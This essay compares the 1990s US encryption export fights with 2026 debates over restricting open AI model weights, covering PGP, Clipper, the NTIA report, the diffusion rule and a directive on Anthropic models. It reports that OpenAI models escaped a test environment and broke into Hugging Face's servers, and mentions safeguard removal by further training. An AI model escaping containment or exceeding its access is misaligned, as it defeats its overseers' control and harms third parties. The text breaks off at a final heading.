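# The crypto wars as an analogy in debates over open AI model weights

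## What were the crypto wars, and why are they compared with open model weights?

The crypto wars were disputes in the 1990s over US government limits on strong encryption. "Crypto" here means cryptography, not cryptocurrency. For most of the decade, exporting strong encryption software required a federal licence, and from 1993 the White House also promoted a scheme under which the government would keep spare keys to private communications. Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups fought both policies. By January 2000 the government had abandoned the spare-key scheme and lifted most of the export limits.

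People now cite the episode as a precedent in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs for a given input, so that anyone can download and run the models. Opponents of restricting this point to encryption as an earlier case in which the US government tried to control something that anyone could copy.

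### Encryption and keys

Encryption uses a secret value, the key, to turn a readable message into text that nobody can read without the right key. In the traditional, symmetric form, one key both scrambles and unscrambles the message, so the two parties must first share it safely. Governments did this by sending couriers with satchels handcuffed to their wrists, the programmer Philip Zimmermann recalled in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a court case. Ordinary people had no comparable solution until 1976, when the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) explain in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history from the think tank New America that argues against new limits on encryption. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only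 the holder of the private key can unscramble it.

A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. An attacker who finds no flaw in the encryption method has to try keys one by one, and every added bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which a home computer of the early 2000s could try in two weeks. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so the search takes 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long. The times below assume an attacker who can test a trillion keys a second.

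| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Place in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | About 1 second | Mass-market software eligible for a fast export review from December 1996 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | Exportable in 1997 and 1998 by companies that promised to develop products with recoverable keys |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months | Ceiling for the mass-market products that the government freed from special encryption controls in 2000 |
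| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 11 quintillion years | Used by Zimmermann's program, PGP |

These figures apply to symmetric keys. Public-key systems need longer keys for the same strength, and the export rules set separate limits for them.

### PGP and the printed book

Until the end of 1996, encryption was on the US munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods that require an export licence. No law stopped Americans from sharing encryption software with one another, but Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic history, describe the export limits as de facto domestic controls. Rather than make a strong product for Americans and a weak one for foreigners, manufacturers often made only the weak one.

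Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. A Senate bill that year included a non-binding resolution favouring "trap doors" that would let the government read encrypted messages, and Zimmermann wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. PGP used keys of at least 128 bits, much stronger than the export rules allowed, according to *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Castro, 2024), which a think tank that opposes limits on open models submitted to the government.

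The program soon spread abroad, and in 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation. Zimmermann said other people had put PGP on the internet. A conviction would have carried 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. In January 1996 the US attorney in charge announced that Zimmermann would not be prosecuted and gave no reason. The case therefore left open whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it.

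While the investigation was still running, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. Source code is a program as people write and read it, and a compiler turns it into object code, the version a computer runs. The press chose a typeface that both people and scanners could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages, compile the text and have a working copy of PGP. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book was outside export control. After getting no answer, it wrote again to say it would go ahead unless it heard back within ten days, and it published the book in March. The department had still not replied when Zimmermann made the declaration. But it had told another programmer, Phil Karn, that a diskette of source code from a different book was a defence article and needed a licence.

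### The Clipper Chip

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 1993) announced a voluntary programme to improve the security of telephone calls while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The programme centred on the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that government engineers had designed for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and federal agencies would store a copy to release to investigators with a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. The scheme offered the public stronger encryption than most people then had, while keeping wiretaps useful.

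Officials were concerned because the same technology that protects business secrets can serve "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals", as the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) put it. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report that went further than the voluntary programme and argued for prohibiting encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. Critics replied that a store of everyone's keys would itself be a security weakness, and that foreign customers would not buy American products to which the US government held the keys. Zimmermann warned the Senate that a future government could use such a system to watch everyone who opposed it.

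In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in Clipper that let users keep the encryption but bypass the escrow, by forging the data that identified the chip's key to investigators. Kehl and colleagues call this the death blow for the chip. The administration kept pursuing escrow for several more years, now in software and with approved private companies holding the keys. Jarvis and Martin attribute the policy's eventual end mainly to the technology industry's argument that escrow would limit its growth abroad. Their evidence includes interviews with about a dozen participants, conducted more than twenty years later, and they acknowledge that people with a legacy to defend may have left things out.

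### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and software with both civilian and military uses. But the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), which carried out the order, stated that the transfer "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items".

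The Bureau of Export Administration published the new terms on 30 December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Encryption exports to every country except Canada needed a licence unless they qualified for an exception. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be released from the special controls after a review of about a week. The rules also promoted key escrow by letting a company export 56-bit products for two years if it submitted a plan to develop or sell "recoverable" ones. Recoverable products let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The company had to renew its export permission every six months by showing progress on the plan.

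### The published exclusion

The transfer created a difficulty for the government, because the EAR do not cover most published software. Under this published exclusion, software that is publicly available without restrictions on its further distribution is not "subject to the EAR" and can be exported without a licence under those rules. Posting it on a public website is enough under the text in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). In 1996, software qualified if it was generally distributed for free or for no more than the cost of copying, so PGP, a free program, would easily have qualified.

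Commerce therefore denied encryption software the exclusion in a 1996 rule, which amended the definition of published software to keep encryption software under control "even when publicly available". The rule also withdrew the related exclusions for fundamental research and university teaching. The Bureau of Export Administration explained that it was controlling the software's capacity to encrypt, not any information the software might convey.

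Three other provisions filled in the picture:

- Putting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach now counted as exporting it, unless the publisher took precautions such as checking that every computer requesting a copy was in the United States. This answered the question that the Zimmermann case had left open.
- A printed book of source code stayed outside the rules, while the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM fell under them. The government reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.
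- Exporters could not invoke foreign availability, the usual ground for relief when buyers can get an equivalent product from another country. The President had determined that encryption exports might do harm even where comparable foreign products existed.

Several programmers and academics, among them Daniel Bernstein, challenged the encryption rules in court as restrictions on speech.

### The relaxation of 2000

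In September 1999 the White House announced a new policy, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into force the following January. Companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses in most of the world, and could export retail products to foreign governments too. Anyone could post open-source encryption code on the internet without prior review, provided they emailed the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it.

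Most commercial products still had to go through a technical review before sale, and some exporters had to report what they had shipped. Exporters also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners in general, but it still wanted to track exports and control sales to other governments.

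The government loosened its special rules for published encryption more slowly. In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), the bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave up jurisdiction over most published object code. It reasoned that anyone can download software once it is public, so removing it from the rules "will have no effect on export control policy". In 2021 the bureau also dropped the email notice requirement for most published source code, as the law firm Wiley described in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*.

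Traces of the 1990s controls remain in the regulations. Section 734.7 still lists encryption software as an exception to the exclusion for published material, and the only encryption software it releases from control is object code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* releases published source code, but still requires a notice for "non-standard" cryptography. Unpublished encryption products still need a licence by default for every destination except Canada, although most qualify for a standing exception. Section 734.7 has one other exception, for computer files that are ready to use in making a firearm, and none for AI models.

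### Model weights and open release

An AI model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. Training sets these numbers, and large models have billions of them. Anyone with a working copy of the weights and software to run them can use the model without paying to train it.

AI developers give people access to their models in different ways. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can monitor what people ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Other arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. A developer can also release a model's weights without publishing the training data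 or the code used to train it.

The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the effects of open release. Users can adapt a model to a new language or task with a little further training, which costs far less than building one. They can keep confidential data, such as medical records, on their own computers. They can also use further training to remove the developer's safeguards, and then share the altered model. Users of closed models also find wordings that get around safeguards, but the developer can see the attempts and respond.

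A developer cannot take back an open release. It can remove the files from the website where it posted them, but people who have already downloaded copies can keep them and share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single site controls distribution. NTIA notes, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect than they do on home computers.

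Like PGP, an open-weight model is a file that its author gives away, that crosses borders easily and that nobody can recall. Opponents of restrictions on open weights draw one practical argument and one legal argument from the history of encryption. Castro makes the practical argument that controls on software anyone can copy do not keep it from people who mean harm, but do place heavy burdens on lawful users and the country's own companies. The legal argument is that publishing weights, like publishing encryption source code, is speech that the US Constitution protects. Rozenshtein (2024) sets out and disputes this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

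## How have US officials treated published model weights?

US officials studied restrictions on published weights in 2024 and decided against them for the time being. In January 2025 they put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed controls on two Anthropic models, which were also closed and which customers used over the internet.

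### The NTIA inquiry

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The department's NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report that July.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that users could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

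NTIA assessed these models by their marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

- It was greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It was greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It went beyond the risk from weights that were already public, since no rule can retrieve those.

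In 2024, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help making weapons of mass destruction than they could already get from the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought rival states could get around US limits on chip exports by building on US open models, but it could not say how much they would gain.

The clearest added harm was sexual imagery of children and non-consenting adults, which open image models had made cheap to produce in bulk. But the models used to make it were too small to meet the order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters. NTIA therefore warned that a badly scoped restriction could miss some of the main harms.

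NTIA weighed three policies. Restricting publication could make it harder for malicious users and rival states to adapt powerful models. It could also slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. Monitoring would give the government time to build expertise, at some cost to taxpayers and to the companies that had to disclose information. Accepting or promoting openness would burden developers least, but it would leave officials less able to understand or respond to new dangers.

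NTIA recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule out future restrictions either.

NTIA acknowledged that under that policy, evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model, when a restriction could no longer do much. It proposed using closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to match them within months or years. Officials would measure that lag and prepare a response before open models caught up. But NTIA also said the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

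NTIA did not base its findings on the history of encryption. Its point about other countries resembles the practical argument people draw from the crypto wars, but NTIA did not cite them. Its closest reference was one sentence, with an endnote, reporting some commenters' view that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software. NTIA took no position on that view. It said any restriction would need constitutional analysis and named export control law as one power the government might use.

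### The diffusion rule

Six months later the government applied export controls to model weights, but only those of closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

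The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It considered weights harder to contain than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It therefore required a licence to export them to any country, including allies. The rule placed no new limits on foreigners using the same models over the internet.

The AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The threshold could rise, because BIS did not control a closed model if it took less computing to train than a model as capable as the best published one would need, according to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

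If matching the best open model on standard benchmarks would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be free of control, even though it exceeded the original threshold. Each stronger open release could therefore loosen the controls on closed models. The government took the opposite approach to encryption in 1996, when it refused to accept the availability of comparable products abroad as a reason to relax controls.

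Whether a company could receive the weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. The rule listed the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A company based and headquartered in those places could receive the weights under a standing exception, without applying for a licence. It could also hold them in most other countries if the facility met strict security standards, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence for companies headquartered anywhere else.

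Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The rule waived the licence requirement for such releases to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, so an American laboratory could keep its foreign researchers on a project.

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to US export controls. A Brazilian developer that used such chips to train a closed model above the threshold would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Argentina.

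BIS exempted open weights partly because it generally does not require licences for published technology, and it cited the NTIA report. It also found that the benefits of publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The word "currently" left BIS room to revise this judgement.

According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, if a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new model stayed outside the controlled category unless the extra training exceeded the higher of two limits: 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. For example, the limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ if that most advanced model had taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and 5 × 10²⁵ if it had taken 2 × 10²⁶. Without these limits, a developer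 could have escaped control by starting from a weak open model and doing most of the training itself.

### Objections to the rule, and its suspension

Critics disagreed about whether the exemption for open models was too generous or too fragile. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that it helped make the controls on weights largely symbolic. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the exemption gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to publish weights. A Brazilian developer, for example, needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Argentina but could release them to the whole world, including China, without one.

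The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that any licence requirement for weights sets a precedent. The history of encryption lends that objection some support, since the Commerce Department denied encryption software the exclusion for published material in 1996. In 2025, however, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the exclusion and tied the threshold for closed models to the best model that anyone had published.

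The controls on weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

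ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations after BIS had said it would not enforce it. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the exception for favoured countries, with its references to ECCN 4E091, though AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

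The department acted because of the models' hacking capabilities, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD. It soon lifted the controls. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

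The directive treated access to a hosted model as an export. That reading of the law is debatable because the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Harvard Law Review's blog published a post that June on whether access to Fable was an export at all. In the earlier diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had controlled where companies sent and stored the weights but said it was adding no restrictions on access over the internet. The 2026 directive therefore went further for closed models than the diffusion rule.

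An article in Lawfare describes the directive as the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. BIS had issued an earlier control, ECCN 4E091, but shelved it before companies had to comply.

The directive took effect quickly because the models were closed and Anthropic could shut them off. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could not have shut off in the same way. The June episode shows that the government was willing to control access to a model it considered dangerous, but not whether controls on published weights would work.

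### Who needed a licence?

The three cases below show how differently the rules treated publication.

| Action | Who needed a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An American posts strong encryption code online in 1995 | Possibly the person posting it, from the State Department | Exporting strong encryption required a licence, but the government had not settled whether posting it online was exporting |
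| A developer posts the weights of a model above the threshold, under the diffusion rule | Nobody | Weights that anyone can download count as published, and BIS exempted them |
| Anthropic lets a Canadian engineer in California use Fable 5 in mid-June 2026 | Anthropic, from the Commerce Department | The directive covered foreign persons inside and outside the United States |

In 1995 a programmer risked prosecution for publishing encryption software, as the investigation of Zimmermann showed. Under the diffusion rule, a developer that published its model weights did not need a licence to export them. If it had instead sent the same weights privately to a company in India, it would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of refusal.

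### Proposals to restrict open models in 2026

The debate turned to open models in the summer of 2026, as Chinese ones came close to matching the best American systems. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a prominent leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the think tank CNAS.

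Two kinds of restriction were under discussion, one on what developers could release and the other on what Americans could use. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes a dispute between government and industry over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most advanced models. Anthropic's statement on open weights mentioned reports that some US officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open models.

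A ban on use would differ from an export control, which restricts what leaves the country. The closest parallel to such a ban in the crypto wars is the FBI's 1992 argument for prohibiting encryption that the police could not read, rather than the export licences that the government required.

Many technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that defends open models. It compares them to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban, and it called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

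US export rules exclude published model weights, but the exclusion is itself a regulation, and the Commerce Department has narrowed it before, for encryption. The Constitution may or may not let it do the same for weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China's support for open models takes advantage of this, but the encryption precedent suggests that the United States may have one.

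Meanwhile, China was also considering limits. CNAS reports that in July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang thought the government was moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

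In October Beijing announced draft export controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS discusses them as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. The US diffusion rule, by contrast, exempted open weights even before BIS stopped enforcing it.

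## Would controls on open weights fail as encryption controls did?

The practical argument against limits on open weights is that they would fail as the limits on encryption did. In his 2024 comment to NTIA, Castro called the encryption limits "impractical", because they did not keep the technology from bad actors, and "counterproductive", because they left Americans less secure. He expected the same from limits on open models, and added that US policymakers could do little about models released abroad.

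Later writers applied the comparison to the events of 2026. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, used it to argue against the June directive on Anthropic's models. *America Should Out-Open China*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, compared AI safety rules to the Clipper Chip. Criminals and hostile states would not have chosen encryption that the US government could open, so the chip would have weakened only the people who adopted it. Coin Center thinks AI safety rules have the same defect if they bind defenders but not attackers.

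The argument rests on three premises:

- **Copying:** Anyone who has the weights can pass on a perfect copy at almost no cost, as Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out.
- **Foreign supply:** Developers abroad can publish equivalent models that US rules do not reach.
- **Burden:** Controls mostly affect people who obey them. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) told NTIA that small companies, which depend on free models they can adapt, could suffer most.

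### What the encryption controls achieved

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up 22% since December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than the 56-bit US standard. On average, the foreign products were as good as American ones.

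Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products on offer, not how many people used them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, and in the 1990s those programs were mostly American. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a review that Congress had requested, a 1996 government study found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption.

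The council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". Diffie and Landau (2000) went further in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, writing that the United States had used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption and had succeeded for forty of them. Both sources favoured looser controls, so neither had reason to overstate the policy's success.

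It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. The council noted that few Americans used encryption either, so some of the low use abroad probably reflected a lack of interest in security. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, similarly argues that intelligence agencies lost little after the government relaxed the rules, because encryption was expensive, awkward and slow, and very few people used it.

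The delay also served a purpose that controls on AI would not. Intelligence agencies intercept messages in bulk, and Diffie and Landau explain that their equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. Even weak encryption would have hampered this work if enough people had used it, so slowing its adoption by ordinary users was valuable. With AI, officials worry most about a small number of attackers who would go looking for a dangerous model. On this point the history supports Castro, because such people could get strong encryption in the 1990s. Foreigners could easily get around the location checks on the strong-encryption version of Netscape's browser or use free foreign software, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015).

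The Commerce Department went on requiring licences for strong encryption for three years after the government moved encryption to it in 1996. This does not support Cody's account, in which the government made the move once it was apparent that nobody could contain published mathematics. Diffie and Landau attribute the change of 2000 to several pressures, including online commerce, open-source software and the government's own wish to buy secure commercial products.

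### What the controls cost

Netscape made a browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for export. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, spent eight days trying keys on about 120 workstations and recovered a test order sent through the 40-bit version. The National Research Council reports that a student at MIT did the same in January 1996, in eight days on a single $83,000 computer.

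Foreign companies took advantage of the restrictions. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory panel that Hoffman and colleagues quote. By the mid-1990s experts were projecting that US companies could lose billions of dollars, according to New America.

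The weak encryption also outlasted the rules that had required it. Web servers had to work with both strong and weak browsers, so Netscape's engineers designed a way for the two sides to agree on which encryption to use. Many servers still offered the weak option in 2015, when researchers discovered an attack called FREAK. Green describes how it worked:

1. A browser asked a website for a normal secure connection.
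2. An attacker positioned between them changed the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replied with a weak 512-bit public key, which some browsers accepted because of a bug.
4. The attacker worked out the matching private key and could then read and alter the traffic.

Working out a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Some servers used the same weak key until they restarted, so working out one key could expose many connections. Scans found the weak option on 36.7% of 14 million websites, including the NSA's.

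*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse the result. With the most common prime, the researchers could attack connections to 80% of the servers that still offered that type of export encryption.

These flaws are weak evidence about AI. They arose because strong and weak products had to communicate, which let an attacker make a strong browser use weak encryption. AI models do not have to agree on a common level of security. Restricting open weights might leave people with worse models, but it would not create the same kind of flaw in better ones. The lost sales are a closer parallel, since customers abroad can turn to a foreign model as they once turned to Brokat.

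### Attackers and defenders

Encryption mainly protects the person using it, though it can also hide evidence of a crime. A capable AI model can carry out part of a crime. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Cody reports that the model completed every step in one of ten attempts. If an open model could do the same, an attacker could run it without a company monitoring its use.

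Supporters of open models reply that defenders need these abilities too. A software flaw has to be found before anyone can exploit or fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used one of its Mythos models to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software so that developers could fix them.

A break-in at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gave supporters a concrete case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to Coin Center, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands and malicious code. It completed the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials and attack data never had to leave the company.

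The case shows that safeguards can obstruct an investigator as well as an intruder, but not that the weights had to be public. A developer could give vetted security teams a closed model with fewer safeguards, or let them run the weights privately. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on open models as porous, but suggests limiting the riskiest models to vetted researchers. But vetting would leave out many people who could use a free download. Stout argues that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices.

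Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, after posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the tool carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Anthropic could at least investigate, because it ran the model.

### Programmers and chips

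One programmer could write PGP, but training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. A government can therefore act before there is a model file to copy. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. FDD (2025) says that controls on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how can delay China's frontier AI.

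The end of the encryption controls gives this argument some support. Diffie and Landau explain that the government had designed its policy for finished products from identifiable manufacturers. The government struggled to apply it once volunteers around the world were writing programs together. A frontier model still comes from an identifiable company, so until that company publishes the weights, officials know whom to regulate, as they did with Netscape.

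Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but argues that chips are heavy objects made in a few factories, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. This is a good objection to controlling model files, but it doesn't weaken the case for controlling chips.

A more serious objection is that Chinese laboratories have released strong open models despite the chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek, whose engineers used their chips more efficiently. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

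The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot built K3 partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot allegedly distilled Anthropic's Fable and used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If the allegations are true, Moonshot got around the controls but still depended on American technology. Closing off both kinds of access might slow the next release. Stout concludes instead that American laboratories should better guard access to their models.

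Stout also cites a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China, which found that the rule reduced imports of the controlled goods at first, but that the affected Chinese companies later spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Chip controls may likewise slow Chinese developers for a time while encouraging China to replace American suppliers. They are also a blunt way to limit open weights, because they hold back Chinese developers whether or not those developers publish their weights.

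### Releases that nobody can reverse

The release of PGP could not be undone, and neither could a mistaken release of an AI model's weights. The US government gave up its limits on encryption and, according to The Cipher Brief, lost little intelligence. But a model that helped someone create a new pathogen could do far more damage.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, acknowledged that open models had not yet caused widespread catastrophe. It argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, and proposed that developers publish an advanced model only after showing they can manage its risks.

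Castro prefers measures aimed at specific harms. He points out that when bank robbers began using getaway cars, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars. That approach suits crimes that police can investigate and deter, but it suits a pandemic less well because a response after the pathogen is first released may come too late.

Even a restriction imposed before release, however, keeps an ability out of public hands only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

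### Who supplies open weights now

China produces most of the capable open-weight models, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In September 2026, the Chinese models included GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not give a reliable trend.

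Suppose the US government stopped an American developer from publishing a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. If the lag in the British estimate held, a foreign open model would match it in roughly four to seven months. The restriction would only delay attackers' access to that ability, but the delay might be worthwhile because defenders could use it to find and repair flaws, as Project Glasswing did.

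The US government has not found a way to stop the foreign releases either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation and raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can export to them. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open models on those grounds, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Stout notes that a listing would not stop an American from downloading a public model.

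The supply of open models is more concentrated than the supply of encryption was.

| | Foreign encryption in 1999 | Foreign open-weight models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it came from | 35 countries | Mostly China, for the most capable models |
| How it compared | About as good as US products | Four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities |
| Who could cut off new supply | Many governments acting together | Beijing, for most of the leading models |

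In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. European governments then learned more about Echelon, a US-led surveillance network, and became more eager to protect their own communications. Diffie and Landau write that in June 2000 the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and close partners.

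One government's decision could matter much more for open weights than it did for encryption. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source but, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. If Beijing adopts strict export controls, fewer strong new models could become available. People would keep the copies they already had, but those would fall further behind the newest models. A US restriction would then be more likely to work than the encryption controls were in 1999.

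### What the June 2026 directive adds

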